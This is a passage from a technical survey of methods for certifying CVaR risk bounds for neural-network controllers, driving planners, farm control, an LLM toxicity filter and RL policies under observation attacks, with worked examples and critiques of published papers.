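| 0.01 | −1 | −0.98 |
| 0.001 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 0.0001 | −1 | +1 |

A system that makes a million decisions a day could fail about 100 times a day and still have an almost perfect CVaR(0.25). If that is unacceptable, the checker should ask for a separate limit on the error probability. About 30,000 samples without an error are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, an error rate below one in 10,000. Using the DKW band at α = 0.0001 instead would take about 150 million samples just to get a bound below 1.

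### What finance learned about backtesting

Banks have a harder version of the checker's problem when they backtest, or compare past forecasts with what later happened. A bank forecasts its risk daily, but the distribution changes from day to day and each day produces only one loss. VaR is still easy to check by counting the losses that exceed it. With a tail fraction of 1%, there should be about 2.5 over 250 trading days. Expected shortfall, the financial name for CVaR, can't be checked with such a simple count.

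In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), Gneiting showed that expected shortfall (CVaR) is not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if some penalty for wrong forecasts has its lowest average exactly when the forecast is correct. Squared error does this for the mean, but no penalty does it for CVaR, as an example shows. At α = 0.5, a network that always scores 0 has a CVaR of 0, and so does a network that scores +1 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest. If a suitable penalty existed, a forecast of 0 would have the lowest average penalty for each network, and so for an equal mixture of the two. But the mixture scores +1 in 12.5% of cases and 0 in 50%, so its CVaR is 0.25.

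Acerbi and Székely argued in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014) that expected shortfall can be backtested, contrary to what some practitioners had concluded. Elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasts, they argued, but testing a single model does not require it. One of their tests adds up all losses that exceeded the forecast VaR and compares the total with the model's prediction. Fissler and Ziegel then proved in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016) that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, so a suitable penalty exists if the forecaster reports both. This largely settled the theoretical dispute, although the Basel rules that base capital on expected shortfall still use VaR for backtesting.

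Elicitability matters when a system predicts a different CVaR for every situation and each situation occurs only once. A checker who can draw thousands of scores from one fixed distribution can test a CVaR bound without it.

Reporting VaR along with CVaR is useful in either case. The checker can use the engineer's VaR as the threshold t in the minimum formula, and the mean of t + (h − t)+/α is then at least the CVaR. Because t is fixed before the fresh samples are drawn, the checker only needs an upper bound on this mean. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality (2009) provides one using the sample variance. For network B at α = 0.1, 10,000 fresh samples typically give a bound of +0.10, compared with +0.21 from the DKW band. A negative bound would take about 205,000 samples, compared with 911,000 using the DKW band.

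## Controllers and changing conditions

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. A steering error may do no harm or may lead to a crash two seconds later, so the failure score has to cover a whole run. Kishida's controller example covered only the next state. Engineers usually test controllers in a simulator, where the scores can be distributed differently than in the real system.

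### Scoring a whole run

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, score a run by the moment at which it comes closest to breaking a requirement. At each moment they measure the distance to the nearest state that would violate the requirement. If the system is already violating it, they use minus the distance to the nearest permitted state. The failure score is

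h = −(smallest of these distances during the run)

Suppose a car must stay at least 0.2 m from the walls. A run in which its closest approach is 0.5 m scores −0.3, and a run in which its closest approach is 0.05 m scores +0.15. The method also handles rules with deadlines, such as returning to a permitted area within a given time.

Each run counts as one sample, as in the robot tests of Vincent and colleagues, so the bounds for samples apply unchanged. Cleaveland and colleagues use the DKW bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller, but their printed formula has 0.9 where the tail fraction of 0.1 belongs, so it would average the worst 90% of runs. However, all their reported CVaRs are above the corresponding VaRs, which suggests that they used 0.1 in the calculation.

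### How much the risk can grow on another system

Suppose a simulated run and a real run start in the same state and meet the same random disturbances. If they never differ by more than Δ, the distance to a violation changes by at most Δ, and so does the score. Because CVaR is coherent,

CVaR(real) ≤ CVaR(simulated) + Δ

If the largest difference D varies from run to run, CVaR(D) can replace Δ, which gives a tighter bound.

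Finding Δ is the hard part. An engineer can combine the Lipschitz constants of the system, the sensor and the network, but the errors compound. If the error grows by 10% per step and each step adds another 0.001, the limit after 100 steps is 138. Δ does not grow this way if the effect of a disturbance stays bounded over time, but that is a strong assumption for a system with a neural network controller. The last option is to estimate D from paired runs. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that this requires runs of the real system, from which an engineer could compute the real CVaR directly.

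They tested the approach on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers through a hallway using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. They trained six networks in simulation and ran each one 50,000 times with each of three sensor models. The first, which was also used in training, adds noise to 21 correct distances. The second drops five random beams for the whole run, as can happen with reflective surfaces. The third is a generative network trained on recordings from the real car. The table gives CVaR(0.1) in metres.

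| Network | Training model | Dropped beams | Learned from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | +0.152 | +0.167 |
| 2 | −0.044 | +0.126 | +0.121 |
| 3 | −0.030 | +0.201 | +0.184 |
| 4 | −0.079 | +0.106 | +0.152 |
| 5 | −0.056 | +0.095 | +0.106 |
| 6 | −0.044 | +0.078 | +0.103 |

Every network passes with the sensor model it was trained with and fails with the other two. Network 1 has the lowest risk under the training model but the second-highest under both others, which contradicts Cleaveland and colleagues' suggestion that the least risky network in simulation will probably do best in reality. Network 4 shows the advantage of CVaR over VaR. With dropped beams, it has the lowest VaR of the six networks but only the third-lowest CVaR, and with the learned sensor model it ranks fourth on both measures.

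Cleaveland and colleagues then used 5,000 paired runs and the CVaR with dropped beams to bound the CVaR under the learned model. The bounds lie between 1.63 and 2.53, 11 to 21 times the values in the last column. Bounds this loose could not certify any realistic car, although Cleaveland and colleagues call them "a bit larger". The paired runs drifted up to 2.9 m apart, but much of this was probably along the hallway, which brings the car no closer to a wall.

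Their other case study was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They ran four networks 5,000 times on a simplified model and 300 times on a detailed physics simulator. The networks ranked the same by CVaR on both, but one network's CVaR went from −5.3 to +8.8, from a clear pass to a clear failure. The figures for the detailed simulator are probably plain estimates, not certified bounds. With 300 runs, the printed VaR bound requires the 106% quantile, which does not exist, and the DKW band would assign the worst possible score to 71% of the CVaR tail.

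### What a simulator leaves out

The inequality with Δ is useful when every run changes a little. Pariente and Indelman cover the case in which a few runs change completely. Let F_sim and F_real be the distribution functions of the score in the simulator and in reality, and let b be the highest possible score. If F_sim(z) − F_real(z) is at most ε for every z, and ε is smaller than α, then

CVaR_real(α) ≤ (1 − ε/α) × CVaR_sim(α − ε) + (ε/α) × b

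This is the DKW bound with the simulator in place of the sample.

Suppose a simulator reproduces the real scores of a driving controller exactly in dry weather but contains no rain, and rain affects at most 2% of real runs. Then ε is 0.02. In the simulator the controller scores +0.9 in 2% of runs and −0.95 in the rest, so its CVaR(0.1) is −0.58. In reality, every rainy run might score +1. The worst 10% of runs would then contain 2% at +1, 2% at +0.9 and 6% at −0.95, which gives the bound

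(0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.06 × (−0.95)) / 0.1 = −0.19

The controller still passes. The reweighting guarantee of the dual form could not cover this change, because rain has zero probability in the simulator.

If the engineer knows the simulator's distribution only from samples, the engineer must add the DKW margin to ε. With 10,000 simulated runs and 95% confidence, the total is 0.032 and the bound is +0.05, so the controller fails. With 50,000 runs, the bound is −0.08. More runs cannot bring the bound below −0.19, and for tail fractions of 0.02 or less it is +1 however many runs there are.

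ε should come from outside knowledge, such as weather records, because an engineer who estimated it from real runs could use those runs to bound the real CVaR directly. In an experiment, Pariente and Indelman replaced a mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian and computed bounds about three times as fast. They estimated ε by simulating both distributions, and the reported times do not appear to include this step.

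The inequality does not help when every run changes slightly. If a worn sensor raised every score in the example by 0.01, the two distribution functions would differ by 0.98 at z = −0.95. With the inequality of Cleaveland and colleagues, the CVaR would rise by only 0.01. An engineer who expects both kinds of change can apply the two inequalities one after the other.

### Conformal calibration for a driving planner

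Conformal calibration measures the gap between prediction and reality on past cases and corrects new predictions by it. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, apply it to a planner that generates 15 possible trajectories for the next four seconds and selects one. Their quantity of interest is the clearance, which is the smallest distance between the car and any other road user, and is negative if they overlap. They predict it either from a single expected future or as a CVaR over many sampled futures. Since small clearances are the dangerous ones, this CVaR averages the lowest values. The calibration has four steps:

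1. Fix the whole procedure, including the rule that selects the trajectory.
2. For each of n past drives, compute the error, which is the predicted clearance minus the actual one.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the correction, where k is (n + 1)(1 − η) rounded up and η is the permitted failure rate.
4. On a new drive, subtract the correction from the predicted clearance. The result is the certified clearance.

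The proof requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. With 150 past drives and η = 10%, k is 136. The error on a new drive is equally likely to have any of the 151 ranks, so it is no larger than the correction with probability at least 136/151, or 90.1%. This guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, because larger errors lead to a larger correction.

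Chang and Ahmed used 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. In the table, CVaR is the average over the worst 10% of predicted futures.

| Prediction | Target | Correction | Actual clearance at least the certified one | Certified clearance of zero or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| CVaR | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
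| Single future | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| CVaR | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

All drives get the same correction, so a few large errors reduce the certified clearance for every drive. CVaR predictions are already pessimistic and seldom exceed the actual clearance by much, which makes the certificates more useful, but the guarantee comes entirely from the calibration.

The guarantee does not bound the CVaR of the actual clearance, so the remaining 10% of drives could go badly wrong. It also applies to all drives together, not to the certified ones alone. If 87.3% of drives receive a certificate and 10% of all drives have a false one, then 11.5% of the certificates are false. In the test, 2% of drives had a false certificate. The other road users in the recordings could not react to the trajectory that the planner selected. In real traffic they would, and the errors might then no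 longer be exchangeable with those from the recordings. Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving, where the car carries out its plans and keeps replanning.

### Searching with CVaR and certifying by counting

Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, also find a plan with CVaR and certify it with a different method. Their example is a simulated vertical farm, which grows tomatoes indoors in stacked layers. The controller sets temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the last 25 days before harvest. The yield must reach 8 kg per square metre with a probability of at least 95%, at the lowest possible cost. The crop's growth parameters are uncertain, and cameras provide only noisy measurements of its mass.

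The method samples possible crops from a Bayesian posterior, given 75 days of measurements. It uses 400 of these scenarios to find a plan that minimises a weighted sum of the expected cost and the CVaR(0.05) of the shortfall. CVaR penalises the worst 20 scenarios without having to choose them in advance, which avoids the slow combinatorial problem of selecting which scenarios may miss the target. The method then simulates the plan on 5,000 new scenarios and counts how many miss the target. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution to turn this count into an upper limit on the probability of a miss. If the limit is above 5%, the program increases the weight on CVaR and tries again with new scenarios, for up to eight attempts in total. It divides a total failure probability of 0.1% among the eight attempts, so a plan passes with at most about 195 misses, or 3.9%.

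The same 5,000 scenarios would not be enough to certify CVaR(0.05) itself. At the confidence used for each attempt, the DKW band would require assuming that 60% of the tail consists of complete crop failures. Counting shortfalls does not require a worst-case value, and it suits a farm that has promised a fixed delivery, but it does not limit the size of a shortfall.

In 200 simulated seasons, Lefringhausen and colleagues certified a plan 155 times, and none of these plans missed the target. In the other 45 seasons, the method reported that it could not certify a plan, which at least warns the operator in time. A planner that ignored the uncertainty missed the target in 119 of 191 seasons. The certified plans cost a median of 24% more than plans made with perfect foresight.

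The guarantee assumes that the growth model and the prior are right and that the posterior samples are independent. The simulation drew its true crops from the same prior, so the results do not show what happens when the prior is wrong. Each guarantee also covers only one plan, so a controller that replans every five days has no joint guarantee for the season unless it divides the permitted risk among the plans.

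### Controlling CVaR while conditions change

Conformal calibration fails if conditions drift, because past errors then say little about future ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, make no assumption about how losses arise, except that they stay within known limits. Their controller adjusts a setting λ after every round, where a higher λ permits more risk. It observes the loss h, computes

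ℓ = c + (h − c)+ / α

and then changes λ to λ − γ × (ℓ − target), where γ is a fixed step size. A large loss therefore makes the system more cautious. The number c is a running guess of the VaR, which the controller also updates every round. By the minimum formula, the CVaR of the recorded losses is the average of ℓ for the best fixed c. Chen and colleagues prove that the changing c gives almost the same average, so holding the average of ℓ near the target also controls the CVaR.

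This guarantees that the CVaR of T recorded losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing λ. The constant is large, so for losses between 0 and 1, α = 0.15 and the step size from the experiments, the permitted excess is about 0.16 after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.01 only after more than two million. The guarantee also covers only the record as a whole, so the worst losses may all come in a single period.

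One experiment filtered toxic answers from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. The filter blocked answers with a machine toxicity score above λ, and a second classifier stood in for human judges. The target for CVaR(0.15) was 0.1. The controller kept the CVaR close to the target whether the answers' toxicity rose gradually or jumped. A fixed filter, set with the group's 2025 method, was much stricter than necessary and kept the CVaR far below the target. However, in every round the controller needs the true toxicity of the answers it has let through, which would be expensive to get from human judges.

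In the other experiment, λ was the share of a portfolio held in American stocks, with the rest in ten-year Treasury bonds. From 1991 to 2025, the CVaR(0.15) of daily losses over a moving window of 180 days stayed near the target of 1%, rising modestly in crises. The proof does not fully cover this case because it assumes that the loss takes its lowest possible value whenever λ falls below 0. A filter that blocks every answer meets this assumption, but a portfolio held entirely in bonds can still lose money. If stocks and bonds both fell sharply every day, no choice of λ could hold the CVaR at 1%.

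### Attacked observations and exponential utility

An attacker may also change what a controller observes while the system itself stays the same. Li and colleagues certify reinforcement-learning policies, which are controllers trained by trial and error on rewards, against such attacks. They measure risk with exponential utility instead of CVaR. For a failure score h, the corresponding measure is

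U(k) = (1/k) × ln E[e^(kh)]

where a larger k means more risk aversion. For small k it is close to the mean plus k/2 times the variance. CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, whereas U(k) counts every case and gives high scores exponentially more weight. For network B, which scores +0.9 in 5% of cases and −0.95 in the rest, U is −0.71 at k = 1, +0.30 at k = 5 and +0.60 at k = 10. As k grows it approaches the highest score, 0.9.

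The tail fraction of CVaR has the same meaning for any score, but k depends on the units. Doubling every score doubles the CVaR, while U(k) generally changes by some other factor. A certified limit on U(k) does imply one on CVaR:

CVaR(α) ≤ U(k) + ln(1/α) / k

This follows from the dual form, because weights of at most 1/α keep the KL divergence from the original distribution at or below ln(1/α). For network B and k = 10, the inequality gives 0.90 at α = 0.05, which equals the true CVaR. At α = 0.1, the best k gives about 0.69, far above the true value of −0.025.

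The certificate relies on smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to each observation before the policy acts on it. The noise partly hides the attacker's change. If the noise has standard deviation 0.05, moving an observation by 0.05 alters at most 38% of the probability distribution over what the policy sees, but moving it by 0.2 alters 95%. Li and colleagues compute the worst effect such a shift could have on the utility, using averages estimated from simulated runs with 99% confidence. Their proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. They argue that this change influences everything that follows, but that does not establish a guarantee against an attacker who alters every observation.

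They then varied the risk aversion used in training. Risk-averse policies generally had better certified bounds than policies trained on the average reward, especially against larger changes, but too much risk aversion made the bounds worse. On a simulated moon landing, the bound improved as the training parameter went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8. The same pattern appeared in a pole-balancing task and a machine-maintenance problem, where the reason is easiest to see. A planned repair costs 2 and a repair after full deterioration costs 5. A risk-averse policy repairs earlier, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to delay a necessary repair. An extremely cautious policy repairs machines that are still in good condition, and the cost of these repairs outweighs the protection.

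An engineer who repeats these calculations should use the formula for U(k) rather than the printed algorithm, because the algorithm applies the exponential at every step of a run instead of once to the total reward.
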